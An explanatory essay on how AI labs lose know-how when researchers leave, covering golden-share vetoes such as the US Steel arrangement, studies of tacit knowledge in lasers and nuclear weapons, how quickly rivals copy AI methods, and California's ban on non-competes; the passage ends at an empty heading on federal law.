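# Staff departures and tacit knowledge: how AI capability leaves a lab without any sale of shares or assets

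## What an ownership veto covers and why a resignation falls outside it

A special share, better known as a golden share, lets its holder veto a short list of company decisions, however small a stake it represents. The holder is usually a government. The name "golden share" comes from Britain in the 1980s, when ministers sold off state companies and kept one in some of them. Britain has a golden share in the defence company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*).

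The share carries an ownership veto, which is a power to block acts of the company or its owners. It usually covers share sales that would change who controls the company, mergers, disposals of important assets, and moves of the headquarters or legal seat to another country. An AI lab's important assets would be its model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work), code, patents and computing hardware.

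An ownership veto does not apply when a researcher who knows how the lab trains its models resigns and joins a rival, because nobody has sold a share or an asset. This is true even though the rival may now be able to do things it could not do before.

Government ownership of AI companies is under discussion in the United States, though mostly in forms other than a special share. OpenAI was in very preliminary talks in the summer of 2026 about giving the federal government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Bernie Sanders that would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company. Both proposals aim to share out the money that AI makes. A 5% holding of ordinary stock would not by itself let the government block any decision. A special share does nearly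 the opposite, giving its holder a say over a few decisions but no money.

### What the US government can block at US Steel

The best recent model of an ownership veto is the one the US government holds over United States Steel Corporation. Nippon Steel of Japan agreed in December 2023 to buy the company for $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The arrangement included a golden share, the first the US government had ever held, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. S&P Global (2025) reported that it is a single share of preferred stock. It pays no dividend, and the government cannot transfer it. The share lets the government appoint and remove one director, and its only other power is to refuse consent.

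The companies' own announcement, Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel's *Nippon Steel Corporation and U. S. Steel Finalize Historic Partnership* (2025), gives the main decisions that need the consent of the president or a designee:

- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised, about $11 billion by 2028
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- re-registering the company in another country
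- moving production or jobs abroad
- buying a significant American competitor
- certain decisions about closing or idling American plants, and about trade, labour and foreign sourcing

US Steel's charter, which is public, bars it from closing, idling or selling its Granite City works in Illinois before June 2027, or any other plant before June 2035, with exceptions for temporary stoppages and acts of God. The company also may not cut employees' base salaries through 2030 without consent, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). Mergers and consolidations need consent too, and any corporate action without it is "null and void ab initio" (void from the start), according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. Consent must be in writing, and Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to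 United States Steel Corporation*, named William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, as the official who gives or withholds it.

The power was used within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the president would invoke the golden share, and on 19 September the company announced that it would keep supplying the plant. This is the White House's account, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025); US Steel declined to discuss it. According to *Tools of Statecraft*, eight hundred people were about to lose their jobs, but Associated Press reported that the company had promised no layoffs. The threat could work because management had announced its decision before carrying it out and was able to reverse it.

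A version of these terms for an AI lab would deal more with shares, weights and licences and less with steel mills, but it would work the same way. The company would propose an action, and an official could veto it.

### Why a resignation triggers none of it

Suppose a government holds a share on these terms in an AI lab, and the researcher who leads the lab's largest training runs resigns to join a competitor.

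The charter forbids the corporation to act without consent, but a resignation is the employee's own act. She can end her employment without a board resolution, subject to whatever notice she owes. She has also signed no agreement with the government. At US Steel, the parties to the security agreement are Nippon Steel, its American subsidiary and the federal government, according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). The clause that voids unauthorised acts doesn't apply to her resignation either, because it covers only corporate acts.

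Some of the US Steel terms concern people, but none of them would let the government block her resignation. The government can block a transfer of jobs abroad, which applies when the employer moves a post. Her post stays where it was when she leaves, even if she joins a lab in another country. The government can also block a cut in base pay, which might keep a few people from leaving, but it cannot use that right to make the lab match a rival's offer. The security agreement also reserves key management positions for US citizens, which limits who may hold those jobs but does not oblige anyone to stay in them.

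Disposing of an asset means transferring ownership of it, or at least some right in it. When an employee resigns, her contract to work for the lab ends, but the lab still owns its weights, code and patents. Even if her departure makes the lab worth much less, the lab has not legally disposed of any asset.

If a drafter added "the departure of a senior researcher" to the list of events the veto covers, the government would have no way to enforce it. Courts in the United States and Britain do not order people to keep working for an employer. Such an order would come close to forced labour, and a judge has no sensible way to check whether someone made to do research against her will is doing it properly. If a researcher breaks her contract by leaving early, the lab can claim damages, and in some places it can get an order that temporarily bars her from working for a competitor.

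A clause aimed at employees would also invite lawsuits from the employees themselves. *Tools of Statecraft* suggests that the US Steel terms appear legally safe, partly because the company consented to them and they seem to infringe none of its constitutional rights. It leaves open whether officers or employees could sue over a golden share that violated their own rights. A term that tied researchers to their jobs would be an obvious target for such a suit, because the US Constitution forbids involuntary servitude.

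An ownership veto could cover the lab's own conduct around the resignation. The lab decides whether to release her early from her notice period, waive a restriction in her contract, or license its code to her new employer. A careful drafter could make each of these decisions subject to government consent. The government could then stop the lab from making her departure easier, though she could still leave.

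### Files, remembered secrets and skill

Know-how is all the practical knowledge a piece of work requires, written or not. How a court treats a departing researcher's know-how depends on the form in which she carries it.

Files are the simple case, because source code, training configurations, internal reports and copies of the weights normally belong to the employer, even if the employee wrote some of them herself. A researcher who copies them to a personal account before leaving has usually broken her contract, and often the law. The lab may well have a record of the copying in its access logs.

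She will also remember things that the lab keeps from outsiders, such as the proportions of the data mixture in its last big training run or the fix that stopped the run from failing halfway. Such a fact can be a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If it qualifies, the law protects it as the employer's even if she took it only in her memory. A lab that gave every contractor access to its training recipes would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps.

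The legal wrong is misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. A departing employee acquired the secret properly, by doing her job, so she does nothing wrong by merely knowing it. She commits a breach if she tells her new colleagues or uses it to build something, but that happens inside a rival's offices, where her old employer cannot see it. A court can order her to return a laptop and not to use what she remembers, but it cannot make her forget, and proof that she has used the secret may be hard to find.

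General skill belongs to the person who has it. Much of it is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that a person can use but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. An engineer who has looked after many large training runs may be able to tell at a glance from a plot of a model's error that something is about to go wrong. Even though her employer paid for the years and the hardware it took her to learn this, courts do not treat the skill as the employer's property, because otherwise nobody could change jobs within a trade.

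So the employer has a claim to the files and to the secrets a researcher remembers, but not to her skill. Those secrets are hard to separate from the skill. Suppose her old lab spent six months on a training method that turned out not to work. At the new lab she never mentions the method or proposes it, and she is unenthusiastic when a colleague does. It is unclear whether she has used a secret or just has good taste. Her old employer can argue that the failed work produced valuable information, and she can answer that she is exercising the judgement any experienced researcher would have, but neither side will find a document that settles the dispute.

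This matters more in AI than the legal categories suggest, because rivals seem to be paying largely for the part that no employer owns. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that, beyond papers and code, the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and an ability to recruit other scientists. The judgement and experience are mostly skill, and the ability to recruit is hardly knowledge at all. This is a reporter's summary of the market, not a measurement, but it fits the labs' practice of giving these researchers senior jobs for years, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted a rival's secrets.

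Employers cannot own an employee's skill, but they can try to keep competitors from using it for a time. A non-compete is a contract term that bars a person from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. During garden leave, a departing employee stays employed and paid but does no work and may not start elsewhere. Because both restrict work rather than information, they cover tacit knowledge, which trade secret law does not. They also restrict a researcher who would never have disclosed anything for as long as one who would have. The law on whether an employer may impose these restrictions varies a great deal from place to place.

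### June 2026

Departures can involve very few people. Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT. Within about two days of his departure, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper soon afterwards. Around the same time, Barret Zoph left OpenAI for the second time, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI.

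That is a handful of people compared with the whole field. The data firm Zeki, whose figures Nolan uses, tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. But only a relatively small group of them have the experience to train and improve the strongest models, and a senior departure can set off others, as Jumper's apparently did. If a government had held a special share in Google's parent company that month, with every consent right on the US Steel list, it could not have used any of those rights to keep Shazeer, Jumper, Adler or Pritzel. The Essential AI deal is less clear-cut because one company was hiring most of another.

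An ownership veto, when it works, stops the sale. Measures aimed at people rarely work as well, and cases ranging from California's ban on non-competes to the prosecution of a Google engineer are evidence of how far each one succeeds. Some measures can stop a transfer. For example, an engineer who never had access to the weights cannot take them. Others, such as garden leave, only delay it. A damages award or a prison sentence may come years after the secret has moved, too late to undo the transfer, though it may deter the next person. The value of a delay depends on what the researcher knows. A training recipe may be obsolete after a year of leave, but the judgement of the person who devised it will lose much less of its value.

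## Lasers, nuclear weapons and AI models: how much know-how moves only with people

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge." "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*. His example was riding a bicycle. A person can ride well without knowing how she keeps her balance, so she can't teach anyone else by writing out instructions.

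Some of an AI lab's know-how moves only with people, and the more of it a lab has, the more departures matter. If rivals can learn a lab's methods only from people who have used them, the lab keeps its lead for about as long as it keeps its staff. Retaining staff protects that lead much less when rivals can work out the methods from papers and products. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for AI, but sociologists have studied it for lasers and nuclear weapons by looking at what happened when one group tried to copy what another had built.

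### Seven laboratories and a laser

In January 1970 British physicists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that a Canadian defence laboratory had built a new kind of gas laser, soon known as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. Earlier gas lasers had worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the current tended to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians avoided this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser rather than along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

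Harry Collins, a sociologist, studied how the skill of building TEA lasers spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each laboratory for the names of others, and checked the result with a questionnaire to every physics department in the country. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

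Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn second-hand, from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

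Ordinary secrecy caused some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. A British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

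Collins's evidence doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from people not knowing what mattered, which is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and how much came from people holding things back, which is not. He also chose a new, hands-on field where he expected tacit knowledge to be unusually easy to see, and he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

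Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved anyone going to work somewhere else for a time. The other eight relied on visits and phone calls. That is awkward for a government worried about resignations, because researchers at rival AI labs also know one another and talk, even though the labs don't give each other tours.

Copying sometimes takes far longer. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how slowly its vibrations die away) around 1980, and Western laboratories did not repeat the result until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of that delay to know-how that had not reached the Western laboratories.

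### Whether bomb designers' skill could be lost

In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied the idea to a harder case, nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including weapons designers and the computing specialists who supported them. They had no security clearance, so they asked about the design process rather than any particular weapon.

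By then the American laboratories had written down an enormous amount. Their simulation programs ran to as many as a million lines. Yet the designers insisted that the programs left out important physics, and that it took experience to know which results to trust. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but said he failed because it was "too dynamic". Another estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

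MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill of designing and producing nuclear weapons could die out, because a skill that nobody practises disappears with the last people who have it. They suggested that after a break of two generations, a country that wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them, even if it still had all the old diagrams.

They supported this with the history of attempts to copy the first American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. Soviet scientists still took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project had taken, and their leader recalled that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

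The British case is more relevant to staff departures, because more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual for the bomb from memory. Britain still needed five years to build a bomb, and the one it tested differed from the one it had meant to copy. Money and bureaucracy explain part of the delay, but each returning scientist had also seen only part of a laboratory that had about 3,000 technical staff by the end of the war. They could list the bomb's components, but none knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

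If frontier AI is like lasers and nuclear weapons in this respect, one researcher takes only a small part of a lab's know-how with her, and even twenty may leave gaps. A rival that wants the bulk of that know-how would have to hire most of the team. When Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, a competition regulator took a related view, finding that the team is the core of an AI business.

The conclusion about nuclear weapons is open to several doubts, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raised themselves. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to say that computers could not replace them, though neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists denied the role of judgement. The years each country took to build a bomb include producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so they don't measure how hard the design was. Related industries, such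 as nuclear power, preserve some of the necessary skills. Anyone starting again would also know that a bomb is possible, which the first builders did not.

Most of the interviewees had also worked on very refined weapons, and a crude one may need much less judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi granted in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The Livermore weapons laboratory once tested something close to this by asking three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, as Nautilus recounts in *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. They produced a design, but much of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came in making the bomb.

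The United States has since stopped nuclear testing, which partly checks the prediction. The laboratories used supercomputers and experiments short of a nuclear explosion to train a new generation of weapons scientists. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* reports that senior managers at the laboratories still say the weapons' reliability rests on expert judgement. The skill has so far survived without full tests, but the laboratories spent heavily to preserve it.

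Overall, the record is good evidence that copying is slow and expensive even with the documents, and weaker evidence that a skill would vanish. Only the first point matters much for AI labs, because they train models all the time and are in little danger of losing the skill.

### What an AI lab can write down

Much of what a frontier lab knows already exists as files, including its code, model weights, data recipes, and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before a training run).

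A lot more know-how could be written down but often isn't. Researchers try many things that fail, and an experiment that failed in March may leave only a badly named folder and two people who remember it. This is normal in organisations. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to collect know-how from staff, draws on earlier research to argue that most of it stays unshared because people are too busy to write it down or never have the informal conversation in which it would come up. A lab could retain much of this know-how by keeping better notes.

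Debugging a large training run, or deciding what to try next, requires judgement closer to that of the bomb designers. An engineer can write down her rules of thumb, but not always how she knows which one applies.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much know-how contributes to a model's performance, compared with computing power, from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to relate each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the computing power used to train it, the period of its release and the company that made it. The company term captures whatever lets one developer get more out of the same computing power than another.

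That term accounts for about 14% of the differences in scores across all the models, and up to 34% in narrower groups. But at the frontier, computing power explains 80–90% of the differences. Know-how was much more evident in small models, where some developers used their computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

Taken at face value, this makes departures from a frontier lab look less serious, because a rival without enough chips can't catch up by hiring. But in the regression, everything that a bigger run achieves counts as an effect of computing power, and keeping a run of that size from failing is itself a skill. In addition, the leading labs compete with each other, and when two of them have similar numbers of chips, know-how accounts for more of the remaining difference. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varies about 41-fold between a single company's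 better and worse models. Some of that variation reflects models built for different purposes, and some may reflect which people worked on them, although the data can't show this.

### How quickly rivals reproduce a method

The best-known recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other labs had their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. It also includes a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic did it in about two weeks.

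Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner case, because the academics who copied it knew only the broad outline of its design from public information, not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months they had a system that scored about 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. John Jumper's move to Anthropic in 2026 therefore can't have released AlphaFold's central idea, which had spread years earlier.

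Once one lab shows that something works, others put real effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, and Britain's first bomb test in 1952 similarly encouraged France to build a bomb of its own. The most valuable secret may therefore be simply that an approach works. OpenAI kept the work behind o1 quiet for about ten months, according to Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the safety group Redwood Research. A researcher who left during those months could have given a rival most of the benefit just by saying that the approach worked. That information lost its value once OpenAI announced o1, so how much a departure gives away depends a good deal on its timing.

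Shlegeris, a well-connected outsider, also guesses that working inside a frontier company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate covers information useful for AI safety, and knowing how something is done is different from being able to do it. Still, the estimate is consistent with the suggestion that secrets don't stay secret for long. For instance, he notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic knew an important result about how to balance a model's size against its training data before DeepMind published it.

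Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, give a rougher measure of how far the followers are behind. Their lag depends on what one tests:

- The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index.
- In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
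- *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, against four to six on public ones. This may mean that the public tests flatter the followers.

All of these figures probably overstate how quickly know-how spreads. Followers can train on a leading model's answers (usually called distillation) and end up with a similar product without learning how the leader made it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Shlegeris similarly argues that the developers of open-weight models are further behind in algorithms than their models' scores suggest.

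Rivals that matched a method within months may still have hired people who knew it. Epoch AI lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information among the ways that methods spread, and the dates don't show which was responsible. The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because copying eventually becomes widely known, while a method that a lab has kept to itself for three years doesn't appear in the evidence at all.

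Followers still have to do much of the work themselves. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy the answers from elsewhere. Soviet physicists also had to do much of the work themselves, even with Fuchs's description.

I would not read any of this as showing that tacit knowledge is unimportant in AI.

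Rivals could reproduce o1 in months because they already employed people who had trained large models for years. Collins saw the same thing with lasers, where the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. So when one person moves between two leading labs, the new lab probably gets a particular method months sooner at most. A move to a lab without that experience could matter much more, provided the lab has the chips to use what the person knows.

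### When AI systems do the research

AI agents now write a growing share of labs' code and run experiments, so more of a lab's know-how can be recorded. Because an agent works through text, its instructions, its edits and the results of each run can all be logged, including failures that a busy researcher would never have written up. The employer owns the log, and it is much easier to prove that a departing researcher copied it than that she used something she remembered.

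Some of the skill may end up in the models. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have tacit knowledge, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the debate. Budding argues that it can, because structure inside the model affects what the model does without anyone having stated it. Collins and Thorne reply that an important kind of tacit knowledge is held by communities of people. For a special share, what a model can do matters more than whether its ability counts as tacit knowledge. If a model can do what a senior engineer does when a training run goes wrong, part of her skill is in the weights, which the lab owns and which an ownership veto can cover.

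How far this has gone is less clear. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, describes agents as better than people at research problems on small budgets and worse on large ones, so people still get more out of additional time and money. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard it expects of employees. If the same holds inside AI labs, people still supply much of the judgement about what to try next, which is the hardest part of their know-how to write down. METR expects the gap at large budgets to close at some point, and if it does, a departing researcher will take less know-how with them.

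However, know-how is easier to take from a lab once it is in files. A researcher can't remember the details of ten thousand failed experiments, but she can download them in an afternoon, and her new employer's AI agents could read every one. The British scientists who came back from Los Alamos had gaps in their knowledge because each had worked on only part of the bomb. A complete set of logs would have no such gaps, so a lab that keeps one has more reason to practise compartmentation, limiting each employee's access to the files she needs for her work.

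## California's ban on non-compete agreements

Compartmentation can keep files from a researcher who doesn't need them, but she still acquires skill by doing her job. Employers usually use non-competes to try to keep that skill from competitors, at least for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in California, where non-competes in employment contracts are void.

### A rule from 1872

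California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few listed exceptions.

California's ban on non-compete agreements dates from 1872 and was not written with technology companies in mind. The state's courts had previously followed the common law, as courts in many other states still do, and upheld restraints on a person's trade if they were reasonable. The civil code that the legislature adopted that year dropped that test.

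For more than a century, it was unclear whether the sentence should be read literally. From 1987, some federal courts read it as banning only restraints that shut a person out of her profession altogether, so a narrower restraint could be valid. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008).

Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. To get the job in 1997, he had to sign a contract that barred him for 18 months after he left from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served, and for a year from soliciting any client of his office. In 2002, after the federal government indicted the firm over the Enron scandal, Andersen sold his group to the bank HSBC, which offered him a job. Andersen would release him from the restrictions only if he gave up his legal claims against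 it. He refused, Andersen dismissed him, HSBC withdrew its offer, and he sued.

Andersen argued that the law banned only contracts that kept a person out of his profession entirely, and Edwards could still work as an accountant for other clients. The court rejected this argument because the legislature could have limited the ban to unreasonable restraints but had not. An AI lab in California therefore can't make a non-compete enforceable by shortening it or limiting it to two named rivals.

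The court also relied on its 1965 ruling that an employer may not cut off a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. A penalty for taking a job also counts as a restraint, which is a problem for any lab that wants departing staff to forfeit their shares for joining a rival.

The 1965 ruling had allowed restraints that are necessary to protect an employer's trade secrets, and the court declined to say whether that exception still holds. It also didn't rule on Andersen's clause against recruiting former colleagues, which Edwards had not challenged.

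### The statutes of 2024

California's legislature found that, despite the ban, employers continued to have employees sign non-competes that were "clearly void" (Morgan Lewis, *California Strengthens Business and Professions Code Prohibiting Employee Noncompete Agreements*, 2023).

A void non-compete clause can still keep an employee from changing jobs if she believes it is valid or doesn't want to risk a lawsuit. In chapter 5 of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, Andrews, Garnero and Holttinen use a survey of 31,762 employees in 14 countries, not including the United States. Of those who had a non-compete, 41% would turn down a job offer that violated it. The share was higher among those whose clause was probably unenforceable.

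Two California statutes that took effect in January 2024 are aimed at this problem. One of them, Assembly Bill 1076, wrote the Edwards ruling into section 16600. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell current and certain former employees that their non-competes were void, according to Freshfields' *Non Competes in California* (2025).

The same bill extended section 16600 to contracts that restrain someone who never signed them. This seems to cover an agreement between two labs not to hire each other's researchers. Such agreements are usually already illegal under competition law, and some of the landmark American cases involved Silicon Valley companies that agreed not to cold-call one another's engineers.

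The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) makes any non-compete that is void under California law unenforceable, wherever and whenever the employee signed it. It also forbids employers to put such a clause in a contract or try to enforce one. An employee can sue for damages and an injunction, and if she wins, the employer pays her legal fees. FW Cook's *California's New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) gives the example of an executive who signs a non-compete with an employer in Texas, where the clause may be valid, and then moves to California to work for a company there. Under the statute, the Texas employer may not try to enforce the clause against her.

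The ban's practical reach outside California is less certain. A Texas court may apply Texas law to a Texas contract, and an employer that sues there first could get an order before a California court has heard the case. English courts uphold non-competes that they consider reasonable, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London could be bound by one.

The statutes also prevent a government from using the terms of a special share to make a lab impose non-competes on its senior researchers. In California, the lab would have to put void clauses into its contracts, which is itself unlawful. Only an act of Congress that overrode the state's law could change that.

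### Sellers of a business

The main exception is for people who sell a business. Someone who buys a bakery doesn't want the previous owner to open another one across the street, so the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 16601* (2023) lets a seller agree not to compete with the buyer. It applies to a person who sells the goodwill of a business (roughly, its reputation and customers) or all of their shares in it, and to an owner whose company sells substantially all its assets together with the goodwill.

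Courts read the exception narrowly. The restriction may cover only the area where the business operated, and it lasts only while the buyer carries on a similar business there. Freshfields notes that a worldwide restriction is possible in theory but rare. If a clause covers too wide an area, a California court will strike it out rather than rewrite it. Lawyers generally treat three or four years after the sale as the longest a restriction can last.

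At an AI lab, the exception could bind few people besides the founders and the largest early shareholders, and only if they sold:

| Person | Could a non-compete bind her? |
|---|---|
| A founder who sells all her shares when another company buys the lab | Yes, if the terms fit the business she sold |
| An employee who sells a stake of well under 1% in the same deal | Doubtful, because a court may see the sale as a pretext |
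| A researcher who has only share options she hasn't exercised | No, because she has no shares to sell |
| A researcher who sells some of her shares to outside investors | Almost certainly not, because she keeps the rest and the investors don't run a similar business |
| A researcher who resigns and keeps her shares | No |

The 1% figure comes from lawyers' practice and a remark in *Samuelian v. Life Generations Healthcare*, a 2024 California Court of Appeal decision, not from the statute. Freshfields says the people a buyer most wants to keep will almost always own more than that, which may be true of a start-up with thirty employees. But at a lab worth $500 billion, 1% is $5 billion, and few researchers can own anything close to that.

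*Samuelian* also loosened the rule slightly by allowing a reasonable non-compete when an owner sells only part of their stake (Redmond and Gressel, 2024). But the owners in that case kept some control over the business and continued to receive its confidential information, so the ruling applies poorly to an employee who sells a few shares.

The exception adds little to an ownership veto because it depends on a sale, and the veto already covers a sale of the lab.

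### Inevitable disclosure

In some American states, an employer without a non-compete can ask a court for a similar restriction under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. The doctrine allows a court to keep a person out of a job because she could not do it without using her former employer's secrets. The employer doesn't have to prove that she took anything or intends to.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior manager at PepsiCo who knew its pricing and its plans for sports drinks, left for a high-level job at Quaker Oats, a competitor. A federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept him from starting the job. It reasoned that unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's secrets in decisions about Quaker's drinks. It also thought that Redmond and Quaker had not been candid.

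A researcher who leads training runs at one AI lab and leaves to lead them at another fits this reasoning well. Her new job is almost the same as her old one, the two labs compete directly, and she can't forget the results of last month's experiments when she plans next month's.

The California Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine completely in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002). Douglas Whyte had managed Schlage's lock sales to The Home Depot and other big retailers, and he left to do much the same job for Kwikset, a fierce competitor. The court agreed that the facts closely resembled PepsiCo's and acknowledged that most American jurisdictions that had considered the doctrine had accepted some form of it.

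Its main objection was that the doctrine creates a non-compete after the fact. Whyte had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete. An order keeping him from the job would have given Schlage a term that it had never paid for and that Whyte had no chance to negotiate. The Edwards ruling strengthened this argument, because Schlage could not now buy even a narrow version of that term.

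The inevitable disclosure doctrine responds to the difficulty of proving that someone has used a remembered secret, and California's rejection of it leaves some of this misuse without a remedy. But applying the doctrine would keep people out of work because of a prediction, including people who would have kept every secret.

### Friday to Monday

Suppose a researcher who leads training runs at a San Francisco lab has accepted a job at a rival across town. She plans to resign on Friday and start on Monday. Whyte's move in June 2000 took longer, about three weeks, but it shows what an employer can do at each stage.

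Before Friday, the lab can have her sign a confidentiality agreement, restrict her access to what she needs, and log what she opens. It cannot make her sign a non-compete, and firing her for refusing would be unlawful. Her own conduct also matters. Whyte accepted Kwikset's offer on 3 June, attended confidential meetings with The Home Depot on Schlage's behalf on 5 June, and resigned on 14 June. Schlage later used the delay as evidence against him.

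She resigns on Friday. California employees can usually leave without notice, so the lab can't insist on another month. It can offer her more money to stay. It can also cut off her accounts, take back her laptop and ask her to confirm that she has kept no files. If her contract contains an old non-compete, the law forbids the lab from threatening her with it.

Over the weekend the lab's security staff can go through her access logs. If they find that she copied files, the lab can ask a court for a temporary restraining order, but it is unlikely to have one by Monday. Schlage applied for its order on 12 July and got it on 25 July, a month after Whyte started at Kwikset. The order left him free to work at Kwikset but barred him from using or disclosing 20 categories of information and required him to return any he had.

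When a researcher joins a rival lab, her old lab can write to the new one to point out her duty of confidentiality, and the new lab will often tell her to respect it. Whyte, who left Schlage for Kwikset, said Kwikset had told him not to disclose any of Schlage's secrets. The old lab cannot legally use a non-compete to stop her from working at the rival. If it tried to and the rival withdrew its offer as a result, she might be able to sue her old lab, much as Edwards sued his former employer.

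In the weeks after an employee leaves, the lab can sue her for misappropriation, but it must describe the secrets precisely and have evidence that she has misappropriated them or threatens to. In Whyte v. Schlage Lock, the Court of Appeal accepted most of Schlage's categories, including its costs, profit margins and manufacturing processes, but found "information about Schlage's new products" too broad. "Our training methods" would probably also be too broad, but the data mixture for a particular training run might be specific enough. Any injunction would last only until the commercial advantage from the misappropriation was gone.

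Suspicious behaviour may not be enough to win an injunction. In response to the order, Whyte handed over a bag of shredded documents and a smaller bag of destroyed disks, and said he had destroyed everything confidential before resigning. The Court of Appeal had "serious concerns" about the evidence, but because the trial judge had refused an injunction, it had to read the conflicting evidence in favour of that ruling. Whyte kept his job, though the trial judge remarked that Schlage could still claim money if it later proved that he had used specific information.

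She may also invite her former colleagues to join her. If her contract forbids this, it isn't clear from the Edwards judgment whether the lab could enforce the clause.

### Federal law

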